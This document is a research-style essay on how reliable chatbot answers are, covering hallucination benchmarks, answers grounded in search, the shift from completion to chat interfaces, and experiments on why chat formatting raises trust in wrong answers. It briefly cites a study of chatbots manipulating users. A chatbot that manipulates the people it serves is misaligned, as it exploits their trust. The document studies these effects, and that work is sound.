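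Models also make mistakes on very short material. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and ran each question several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly. These models got every set right at least once, but they got all four variants right on every run for only 80.5% to 92.4% of the sets. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

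This comes closest to measuring the lack of repeatability that Andy Baio objected to. It overstates the problem for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. A tenant who can paste the lease as text should probably do that rather than photograph it.

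### From search

Language models with search can now usually answer a short factual question if someone has published the answer in plain words. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on the original SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini, working from memory, got 16% right in tests by Kalai and colleagues, but the models differ, so the whole gain can't be credited to search.

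HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge breaks the replies into single claims, finds the cited sources, reads them in full (including PDFs) and checks whether each source is correctly identified and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions instead.

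About 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were hallucinations with search, compared with about 60% without it. GPT-5.2-thinking had about the same rate as Opus 4.5 with search. Those search results were the best among the models tested in early 2026, and today's models may well do better.

The typical error is easy to miss because the model cites a real, relevant source for a claim that the source doesn't contain. In one of the paper's examples, a model cited the correct 2024 paper on SimpleQA but stated that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge." SimpleQA in fact requires answers that don't change over time. A user who clicked the link would find a real paper on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the mistake. Models can also make up sources, as Sadeddine and colleagues point out, but a dead link is easy to notice.

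On a sample of more than 120 claims, two human annotators agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a passage supported the claim, and the automated judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. The 30% figure is therefore rough, but an error of that size in the judge couldn't explain a drop from 60% to 30%.

Fan and colleagues also found that hallucinations increased in later turns as early mistakes carried over. If the model first guesses that the tenant's notice period is sixty days, it may later calculate a moving date from that guess. Letting the model reason before answering reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning didn't always reduce them further.

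Other errors come from facts that have changed or that differ from place to place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a few cases, the same question got materially different answers at different times.

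An answer can match its cited source and still be wrong for the user. A page about notice periods in England may support every word of a reply and still mislead a tenant in Scotland, where the law is different. An evaluator that only compares claims with their sources would pass that reply.

### Why the scores don't line up

It is tempting to put the results for the three routes side by side and subtract. The table shows what each number counts.

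| Route | Test and model | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | Wrong answers, as a share of the questions it didn't get right |
| Supplied text | Vectara's harder set, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | Summaries with unsupported information |
| Supplied text | GDP.pdf, GPT-6 Astra | 33.2% | Tasks on which the reply met every criterion |
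| Search | SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking | 95.1% | Questions answered correctly |
| Search | HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 30% | Claims with a wrong source or without support in the source |

Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions on AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 3.1 Pro added something unsupported to 10.4% of its summaries. These rates don't show that recalling a fact is safer than summarizing an article in the prompt. The models are from different generations, and Carbon was allowed to abstain, which is rarely practical when the task is to write a summary. A summary also has more chances to fail than a short answer, because it contains many claims instead of one and fails if any of them is unsupported.

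The choice of questions can affect a score more than any other factor. Test designers discard questions that current models answer easily, so a score partly reflects how hard the designers worked to find difficult ones. Vectara's results rose from under 1% to over 10% when the articles changed.

Even one company's reported hallucination rate for one model can change. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it lowered the model's rate in the announcement from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune (2026) found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra still had the lower rate, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

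Only the comparison within HalluHard bears on Willison's claim, because it changed the search tool but kept the same model, questions and judge. Access to sources cut the hallucination rate by about half. The test probably makes answers from memory look less reliable than they are, because it requires citations, and recalling a fact's exact source is harder than recalling the fact. It also covers only text that the model found itself, and none of the other tests makes the same comparison for documents that the user pastes in.

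The text-tool picture is correct that language models answer more reliably from supplied text than from memory, but no single number can describe the difference. Supplying the text helps far more with a question about a tenant's lease than with one about the capital of Australia.

### The case against the text-tool picture

Willison gave up part of the advice in 2025. In April he wrote in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now* that OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models had changed his mind about search chatbots, which he had distrusted since the invented details of 2023. In September he wrote in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* that the advice not to use chatbots as search engines had been great for several years but no longer was.

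The 2023 products searched first and answered afterwards, so poor results led to a poor answer. The newer models can search while reasoning. Before they begin the reply, they can run a search, assess the results and search again if something is missing or doubtful. Willison suspected that this takes a strong reasoning model, because so much of what a search returns is spam or deceptive.

One of his examples was a question about the official legal name of the University of Cambridge. The model's visible reasoning began with a probable answer from memory, "The Chancellor, Masters, and Scholars of the University of Cambridge." The model then searched to confirm the name, compared the wording on several sites, including the commas, and gave the same answer with a link to the university's own page. This took 19 seconds. Kalai and colleagues' concern about guessing matters much less when the model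 checks its guess by searching before it answers.

In a longer example, Willison asked for a diagram of the vaults at a restaurant on the quay in Exeter, in a building cut into a cliff. After several rounds of searching, the model said it had found none, which was better than inventing one. It named an archaeological report from 2000 that probably contained a diagram but wasn't online, and offered to draft an email to the archivists. Earlier in the same session, it had offered to overlay the site on a map but produced only three orange crosses on a blank chart.

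These examples come from one person, and Willison is an unusually practiced user who always opens the reasoning to check how the model reached its answer. He still called the system "not entirely trustworthy," and said in April that he might skip his own fact-checking only on low-stakes tasks. But his impression fits the high SimpleQA scores with search. It is also compatible with the HalluHard results, since a question about cake pops at a railway station needs one or two facts, while a reply about medical guidelines may contain dozens of claims.

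The text-tool picture still explains where good answers come from. The answer about Cambridge was grounded, and it was reliable because the model had the university's page in its context window. But the advice that users should bring the facts themselves is less useful now that a chatbot with good search can fetch public facts, often faster than the user could.

The AA-Omniscience paper argues that a model needs stored knowledge to search well, because it has to interpret the terms and acronyms in a question before it can look for the right thing. A model that has no stored knowledge of what a "break clause" is, for example, will have trouble finding the law on it. The paper also argues that a model that is good at recognizing gaps in its knowledge will search when it needs to and not otherwise.

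A stronger objection is that models now produce correct answers that nobody had written down. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The work also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, which Kelly and colleagues mention alongside OpenAI's results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. There was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a user to paste in or a search to find, so the text-tool picture is false if it means that models can only rearrange text they already have.

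Forecasting results support the same conclusion. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie. The answers didn't exist when the systems made their forecasts, so no supplied document could have contained them.

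Chiang's point about arithmetic is that a model can work out answers nobody has written down. This may also apply to proofs, which are much harder but still follow from premises the model has. The tenant's notice period doesn't follow from those premises, so a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is no more able to work it out than GPT-3 was.

The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model to accept the proof. People trust the forecasts because of their record on many questions with known outcomes. Both differ somewhat from an oracle, whose single answer people believe because of where it came from.

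Success on the hardest problems does not carry over to easy ones. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of overall capability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Which questions suit an oracle

A user can now reasonably accept an answer that a leading chatbot gives from memory if the fact is settled and widely documented. An answer about a more obscure public fact is also reasonable to accept if the chatbot searches for it and the reply makes only one or two claims. If a mistake would be serious, the user should open the link and find the sentence that supports the answer, because checking only that the source exists would miss the most common error in HalluHard.

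Problems with testable answers are also good candidates, however hard they are. Willison pasted in a program that used an outdated Google library and asked o4-mini to find the replacement and update the code. He ran the new version, and it worked. Forecasts suit a user who will rely on many of them and treat each as a probability. If a tenant is told there is a 70% chance that rents will fall by spring, there is still a 30% chance that they won't.

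Treating a chatbot as an oracle still fails for specialist details recalled from memory, especially when the model seldom declines to answer, and for long, detailed answers with many citations that the user doesn't intend to read. It is risky for rules that have recently changed or that vary by place, even with search, unless the user states the place and checks the date. It fails completely for private facts the chatbot can't access, however capable the model is.

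The lease question combines several of these. A tenant could paste in the lease, name the city, and ask the chatbot to search for the current law on ending a tenancy early and quote both the clause and the statute. The tenant can quickly check both quotations against the originals. Relying on the chatbot to determine whether the statute overrides the clause is riskier, and the tenant may still want a housing adviser for that.

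## What the chat format suggests to users

A chat window shows very little about where an answer's facts came from or what text the model had to work with, and less than the interface that came before it.

### From completion box to conversation

Outside developers first used GPT-3 through an interface that OpenAI (2020) described as "text in, text out." The user supplied some text, and the model returned a completion, which was more text that continued the pattern. In an example from *Knock knock; Who's there?* (Benson, 2020), the prompt listed places in San Francisco, such as Golden Gate Park and Haight-Ashbury, and ended with the name of another city and a colon. When the city was Madrid, GPT-3 added Gran Via, Santiago Bernabeu Stadium, Torre Tagle, La Gran Espanola and Toledo. Toledo is a separate city, and Torre Tagle is a palace in Lima, so the completion format didn't prevent hallucination.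 But the user had typed the start of the list and could see that the model was continuing it.

People who didn't write code could use GPT-3 on a web page called the Playground. *How to use the GPT-3 language model* (Willison, 2022) describes a text area with a sample prompt in gray ("Write a tagline for an ice cream shop"), a Submit button and a panel of settings. Willison typed "Three reasons to start a succulent garden," and the model's numbered list appeared directly below in the same text area, on a green background. Users could edit any of the text, including the model's part, and press Submit again to get more, so the prompt and the reply were visibly one document.

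The move from documents to questions was gradual. The gray sample was already an instruction rather than an opening sentence, and OpenAI had by then trained a version called InstructGPT to follow instructions. *Using GPT-3 to augment human intelligence*, an essay from the same year, describes its author asking the program questions and also starting essays for it to finish. Still, people found the Playground confusing. When Willison ran a Twitter poll on whether people had tried GPT-3, the most common answer by a clear margin was "No, I don't know how to."

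ChatGPT removed that obstacle in November 2022 by splitting the document into messages. OpenAI (2022) said the dialogue format let the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. OpenAI also used the format in training. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company converted its existing instruction data into dialogue. Its launch post compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus had come and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the dialogue format.

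The same post listed problems that the format made easy to miss. ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." When a request was ambiguous, it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. It was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Chat soon became the standard for developers too. OpenAI last updated its completion interface in July 2023, and Microsoft's *Learn how to generate or manipulate text using the legacy completions API* recommends chat for most purposes. In Microsoft's example of the older style, the prompt is "As Descartes said, I think, therefore," and the model continues with "I am." The prompt is clearly an unfinished text rather than a question to an expert. A chat model also continues a text, but the user sees only the messages.

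### What the window shows and what it hides

A word processor lists its commands in menus and grays out the ones that won't work. If the user hasn't selected any text, "Cut" is gray, so the user knows to select some first. A chatbot's empty box gives no such signal when a user asks about a lease without providing it. This lack of a signal is central to Anthony Bucci's objection to the calculator comparison. Users can easily conclude that the chatbot can answer any question the box accepts.

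The box also looks like a search box, and Matt (2025) argues in *What people do with an empty text box* that Google has trained people to expect any similar field to work like one. He asked several chatbots for the date of the next Formula 1 race, which was the Chinese Grand Prix on March 23, 2025. Claude, which then had neither web access nor the current date, answered as if it were still autumn 2024. An OpenAI reasoning model had the current date but not the race calendar, and gave a different wrong answer. Perplexity, which searched the web first, answered correctly. He entered the question the same way in all three, but only Perplexity ran a search. Anthropic added search to Claude minutes after Matt published the post.

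Placeholder text, the gray words in an empty box, can suggest what to type. The Playground's sample was a request for a piece of writing. By 2025, according to Matt, chatbots often had "ask anything" in the box, which invites questions but doesn't prompt users to supply a document. This difference in wording could determine whether the tenant includes the lease.

Several chatbots also warn that some of their information may be wrong. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, doubt that knowing about the risk is enough, especially when the information is presented in a conversational style. A general warning also doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it applies equally to an answer about the capital of Australia and to an invented notice period. A user who sees the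 warning under a hundred correct answers has good reason to stop reading it.

Because a chat involves taking turns, users bring expectations from human conversation to it. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation assume the other person is trying to be truthful, and Anderl and colleagues suggest that users extend this assumption to chatbots. People also expect a speaker to mention when important information is missing. A housing adviser who hadn't seen the lease would ask for it, so a tenant may take a direct answer from a chatbot as a sign that it didn't need the lease. The word "I" also suggests one continuous speaker who remembers the conversation, though the model has only the text to work from. Tone may matter as well. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm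 than when it was neutral.

Conversation can, however, make missing information more noticeable. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* presented the same restaurant information as a conversation or as a Yelp-style listing. When the restaurant's letter grade was missing, people given the conversation were more likely to bring it up, and more likely still if they heard a pause where the grade should have been. The benefit depends on an audible or visible gap, which a chatbot creates when it replies "I haven't seen your lease" instead of guessing "sixty days."

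A chatbot also usually returns a single answer, whereas a page of search results, as Willison noted, lets the reader compare sources. A tenant in Scotland searching for notice periods might notice that the top result is about England, or that two sites give different periods. A single answer hides choices such as which source to believe and which country's law to apply. Links can reveal some of these choices, but *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), which examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems, concludes that current designs often turn references into "static decorations" instead of tools for checking.

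The single answer is also convenient. In research that Yazan and colleagues review, people choosing the best of several options visited fewer websites with ChatGPT than with Google and did no worse. Another study gave people 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing Search. They performed equally well with both, but with the chatbot they made less effort, were more satisfied and felt more successful. That last result is a little worrying, since they felt more successful without performing any better.

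A model's clear prose can also make its errors hard to notice. A weak web page often shows signs of it, such as an old date, a broken layout or a snippet that is obviously about something else. A model writes a correct notice period and an invented one in equally clear sentences, much as Chiang's photocopier printed the wrong room sizes crisply. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense," but a notice period of sixty days can sound as reasonable as one of ninety.

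The last omission is the context window. A word processor shows the document that its commands will change, and the Playground worked in much the same way. A chat window shows the messages but usually leaves out the rest of the text the model receives, such as the system prompt and the full search results. It may also keep showing messages that the model no longer receives, so a tenant who pasted in a lease a hundred messages ago can't tell by scrolling up whether the model can still use it. Some other interfaces do show the material a model is working from.

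### Experiments that keep the words the same

The studies comparing ChatGPT with Google and Bing Chat with Bing Search tested whole products. Participants saw different information as well as a different format, so the effect of the format can't be isolated from the results. To isolate it, an experiment has to present the same words in different formats.

Anderl and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 556 people in the UK received answers to six general questions, such as what to do on meeting a wolf and how many people died on the Titanic. One group read static pages that looked like Wikipedia, another watched recordings of ChatGPT typing the same answers, and a third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking them. Three of the answers were accurate, and three contained two to four errors each. Spotting some of the errors took no special knowledge.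 The wolf answer, for example, correctly recommended making loud noises, but the reason given was that this would help the person go unnoticed.

Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The researchers report effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting the other factors aside. The presentation explained 11% and the accuracy of the answer 22%. The interaction between them, which measures whether the presentation changed how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones, explained 3%. In the second experiment, with 666 people and four questions, presentation explained 3%, accuracy 6% and the interaction 2%.

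Anderl and colleagues conclude that a conversational style makes it harder to judge information that contains errors. The evidence is strongest for voice, since in both experiments people who heard Alexa were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones than people who read the static page. For typed chat, the difference from the static page was statistically significant in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212). The paper's abstract reports better error detection with static text than with either kind of agent, which is a stronger claim than the typed-chat results support.

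An earlier experiment had found no effect of the format. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed each of 606 people four short encyclopedia texts on subjects such as Canada and malware, two taken from Wikipedia and two written by ChatGPT. Participants saw the texts as they would look in ChatGPT, in Wikipedia or as plain text. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness were almost identical across the layouts, with medians between 4.25 and 4.33 out of 5. Participants found the texts ChatGPT had written clearer and somewhat more engaging (effect sizes r = 0.26 and 0.13) and read them faster, but rated them no more competent or trustworthy.

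Anderl and colleagues suggest that the conversational side of ChatGPT was less noticeable in that experiment, which used still images. Another explanation is that participants had essentially nothing false to believe, since Huschens and colleagues checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes.

A newer study supports the second explanation. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also used still images, but two of the four texts were false. One promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other said that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The 405 participants, in a study conducted in Polish, each saw all four texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. They rated credibility from 1 to 5:

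| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to the true texts. The false texts scored about 0.4 points higher in the chat, and almost 0.7 higher in the forum, than in the article. This cut the gap between true and false texts from about one point in the article to about half a point in the chat. The interaction between format and accuracy accounted for 7% of the variation, more than Anderl and colleagues found. If the format matters only when the text is wrong, an experiment that uses correct texts, like that of Huschens and colleagues, won't detect its effect.

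Even in the chat format, the false claims' ratings averaged below the scale's midpoint of 3, so participants still tended to doubt them. The study used only two false texts, and 80% of the sample were women, many of them students. The formats also differed in ways unrelated to conversation. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise, which could explain why the forum did best. In both this study and Anderl's, participants looked at somebody else's conversation, and people may judge an answer differently when they have asked the question themselves.

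### Chat against a dashboard

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) measured the decisions people make after seeing an AI system's answer, which credibility ratings don't show. (XAI is short for explainable AI, methods for showing why a system made a prediction.) They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided on their own, then could change their decision after seeing the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

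Five groups of 61 or 62 people differed only in how they could explore the reasons for the prediction. One group got no explanation. A second had a dashboard with tabs for charts and other explanations. A third could get the same explanations from a simple chatbot by choosing from set questions. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that also steered them toward the factors they had named as important. The last group could type anything to a GPT-4 chatbot, which selected suitable explanations and rephrased them.

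| Explanation | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to a right answer from the AI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Set-question chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Set-question chat with steering | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| LLM chat | 11% | 48% | 63% |

The first column of figures measures resistance to overreliance. People with the LLM chat almost always gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and did so significantly more often than people with the dashboard. They were also worse than every other group given explanations at identifying which factors had most influenced the AI. He and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. Fluent explanations may have strengthened that feeling.

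The chat format alone seems to have had less effect. Neither set-question chatbot differed significantly from the dashboard in how often people kept a right answer, which suggests that the LLM's free-flowing conversation was the cause. But the LLM chat didn't differ significantly from the set-question chats either, and that comparison is the one that would isolate what the LLM added. The figures are also noisy, because only three of the ten predictions were wrong, so each participant had at most three chances to keep a right answer against a wrong prediction. The LLM group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, so some of them may have been tired.

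Every kind of explanation, including the dashboard, cut the rate at which people stood by a correct answer by roughly half or more. Yet overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the five groups, and all of them scored below the 70% that someone would have got by accepting every AI prediction. In this task, the benefit of deferring more to the AI partly offset the harm. That won't be true where the AI is usually wrong, as with a notice period it has no way to know.

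*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, May 2026) seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In the study, 20 people, 18 of them from computer science, used both a factory dashboard and a GPT-4o chatbot that drew on the same data. They looked up figures and made decisions, such as which cutting machine would save the most energy if it switched itself off when idle.

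Twelve people rated the chatbot as more useful, two preferred the dashboard, and six rated them equally. Eight were more confident with the chatbot, eight with the dashboard, and four were equally confident with both. Fifteen said they would use the chatbot when speed mattered, and three the dashboard. When they needed to be confident in the result, 18 would choose the dashboard, two would choose both, and nobody would choose the chatbot alone. The chatbot was significantly faster on only two of the four tasks and clearly more accurate on one.

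The interviews suggest why. One participant said that seeing the raw data in the dashboard made them more confident in the result. Others distrusted the chatbot enough to repeat a question and see whether the answer changed, which used up some of the time the chatbot had saved. Repeating a question is a sensible test because models usually choose tokens partly at random, but a model can also give the same wrong answer twice.

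These people knew more about computing than most chatbot users, and they had just used both interfaces, so they could compare them directly, which a tenant with only a chat window can't do. They were also saying what they would do, whereas He and colleagues recorded what people did, and the two can differ. Anderl's participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than chatbots or voice assistants, yet found specific statements more credible when one of the agents delivered them. Changing attitudes may not change decisions either. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matched a model's claims to evidence and lowered trust in the model (d = 0.44) without significantly changing how much people relied on it. Wariness of chatbots in general is therefore weak evidence that a person will be wary of a particular answer.

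### Format, fluency or beliefs about AI

People give a wrong answer more credence when it appears in a chat. The cause may be the conversational format, the fluent wording, or what people already believe about AI.

The wording can't explain the results of Anderl's team or of Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, since both kept it the same in every format. Ease of reading is also an unlikely cause, because Anderl's participants found the typed chat and the static page about equally easy to process. Huschens and colleagues varied the wording, and ChatGPT's prose improved ratings of clarity but not of trustworthiness. The best evidence for fluency comes from the LLM chat in He's study, but the crucial comparison there was inconclusive. Fluency could still matter a lot outside these experiments, where the alternative to a chatbot's answer is often a badly written web page.

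The evidence that prior beliefs about AI affect credibility is fairly weak. In Anderl's second experiment, half the participants saw versions without the ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia brands, and this made no difference (p = 0.97). Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no relationship between how often people used language models and how credible they found the ChatGPT texts (r = 0.01). The forum result also suggests that belief in AI isn't necessary, since false claims gained even more when they seemed to come from a person. But users can still recognize a chatbot without its brand, so their beliefs about AI may still affect them. Those beliefs may also matter more when users decide whether to check an answer, since Yazan and colleagues found that prior trust in chatbots helps predict who does.

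That leaves the format as the best-supported explanation for now, though the term is broad. Anderl's participants felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched ChatGPT type (3.7 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment) than when they read the static page (2.5). People who felt this more also gave higher credibility ratings but, as Anderl and colleagues point out, this is a correlation. They didn't vary the feeling independently, so something else could have caused both.

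A better experiment would vary the three possible causes separately. Participants would see an answer as a chat or a static page, in fluent or plain wording, and labeled as the work of an AI or a human expert. Some of these eight combinations would have been useful in the earlier studies. For instance, He and colleagues had no dashboard with LLM-written explanations, so they couldn't tell whether people were responding to the LLM's sentences or to the conversation around them. Some of the answers would have to be wrong, because correct ones seem to show no effect.

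Such an experiment needn't be enormous. In the Polish study, the chat format raised the credibility of false texts by 0.38 points, and ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.86, which gives a standardized difference d of 0.44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

N = 31/d²

people in total, or roughly 160. The same 160 could test all three causes, since each cause splits the whole sample in half. Finding out whether the causes reinforce each other takes more people. To learn whether a chat format adds more credibility under an AI label than under a human one, researchers have to compare two differences, which doubles the standard error. They would need four times as many participants, about 640, to detect an effect of the same size.

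Researchers could then separate the effects of the format's cues further by changing one at a time. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) does this with indicators of accuracy. One group sees a high- or low-confidence label under a chatbot's answer, and another sees the same information in a more prominent bubble, so any difference between the groups comes from prominence. Researchers could test the typing animation, the word "I" and the single answer the same way. Anderl and colleagues propose making a static page feel more human by reminding readers that people wrote it, or making a voice assistant sound more mechanical.

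The outcome a study measures matters as much as the conditions it compares. In one possible study, participants could type their own questions about a lease and receive a wrong notice period, with the lease one click away. The researchers would record who opened the lease and what date each person chose for giving notice.

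## What users believe, and what they leave out

A tenant's first message to a chatbot depends partly on how the tenant thinks it works. Someone who imagines a program that continues a text has good reason to paste in the lease, while someone who imagines a huge store of answers has no obvious reason to.

### Lookup, script or prediction

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI. Their own write-up concentrated on attitudes, but they released the full data, which Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used to examine what people understand. One question asked what an AI system is actually doing when it responds to a prompt:

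| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. If these are the roughly 30% of respondents who use chatbots at least sometimes, their figures have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 3.2 for the whole sample. The survey therefore can't show whether users understand slightly more or less than other people, but it does show that most users don't learn how chatbots work from using them.

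People knew much more about what chatbots do than about how they do it. Eighty-six percent correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When asked how AI systems learn to write, only 39% said that they read huge amounts of text, and 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules. Fifty-one percent knew that a hallucination is something the AI made up, while 21% thought the term meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

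The database figure is less reliable than it looks, because the four shares add up to 100%, so people who didn't know apparently had to pick an answer anyway. If they chose at random among all four answers, each answer got a quarter of the guesses. Only 6% of respondents chose the human writer, so at most 24% were guessing, and at least 39% had some reason to choose the database. But many guessers would probably have ruled out the human writer. If they chose at random among the other three answers, up to 63% of respondents could have been guessing (three times the 21% who chose the script). The share who really leaned toward the database could then be as low as 24%, and the share who really leaned toward word prediction as low as 7%.

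The answers also fit current products badly. When a chatbot searches the web, the software does look something up, and the model then writes a reply using the results. Someone who mostly uses Perplexity, which searched before answering the Formula 1 question, might reasonably prefer "looking up" to "guessing". The approved answer is also incomplete because it leaves out search and other tools, as does the "just autocomplete" slogan that Lin rejects. A well-informed respondent could therefore have hesitated between the two answers.

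Even with search on, the word "exact" in the database answer is still wrong. A database query that matches no record returns nothing, so a user who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers can take any reply as proof that a record exists. If the chatbot gives the tenant a figure of sixty days, such a user would assume it found that figure written down somewhere. But a language model can produce the same answer when no such record exists.

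Mishra suggests that the lookup belief may cause much misplaced trust in AI. This is plausible, but the survey figures don't show a link between the two. People can also learn to be careful without learning how replies are made. In the survey, 51% of respondents knew what a hallucination was and only 28% chose word prediction as the way replies are made, so at least 23% got the first question right and the second wrong.

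### In users' own words

An open question avoids the problem of ready-made answers. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, then sorted their answers into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, though about one person in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. The closest equivalent on how chatbots work is a set of interviews and focus groups, which can't supply reliable percentages but do show how people reason. Researchers call people's informal explanations "folk theories".

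The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025 for *Chatbots for News* (2026). All used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens, showed the interviewer how they used a chatbot, and talked through some of their past conversations.

Most interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* lacked words for what a chatbot does with a question, so they talked about it "thinking" and "reading". For some this was only shorthand. Others seemed to take the words literally, and assumed that the chatbot had read and understood every page it linked to, so the reply had to match the page. But in the HalluHard test, the typical error was citing a real source that didn't support the claim. One interviewee in India called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information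 people have stored. Others thought chatbots collected data from places such as Google and YouTube.

The interviewee's comparison to a library is close to the survey's database, and the interviewee came up with it without a list of options. This is some evidence that the belief is more than a product of the survey's wording. When a chatbot gave a wrong answer, though, the interviewees gently scolded it and asked again, with a patience they didn't extend to news articles. They seem to have thought of the chatbot partly as a store of facts and partly as a helpful person.

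Users may often mix different beliefs about how a language model works. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behavior by chatbots, found that participants credited a model with human-like reasoning while accepting that it was statistical. The explanation they settled on affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves for the manipulation.

Folk theories also affect how people interpret nonsensical replies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computer science background, or a lot of experience with language models, treated a bizarre reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening. The experienced users' theory accounts for bad replies, though it isn't necessarily more detailed than the novices'.

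In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to find out where such theories come from. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", compared chatbots with familiar objects, and drew conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots. These theories shaped how they then used the chatbots. Learning from conversations works badly if a chatbot responds to requests it can't fulfil as fluently as to those it can, because users don't see it fail.

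### From a belief to a request

Even a user with a fairly accurate theory has to turn a goal into a message. Interface design researchers have long described two gaps that users must cross. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the user intends and the actions the system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system produces and what the user can understand of it. A chatbot considerably narrows the gulf of execution because the user can state an intention in ordinary words instead of hunting for a command.

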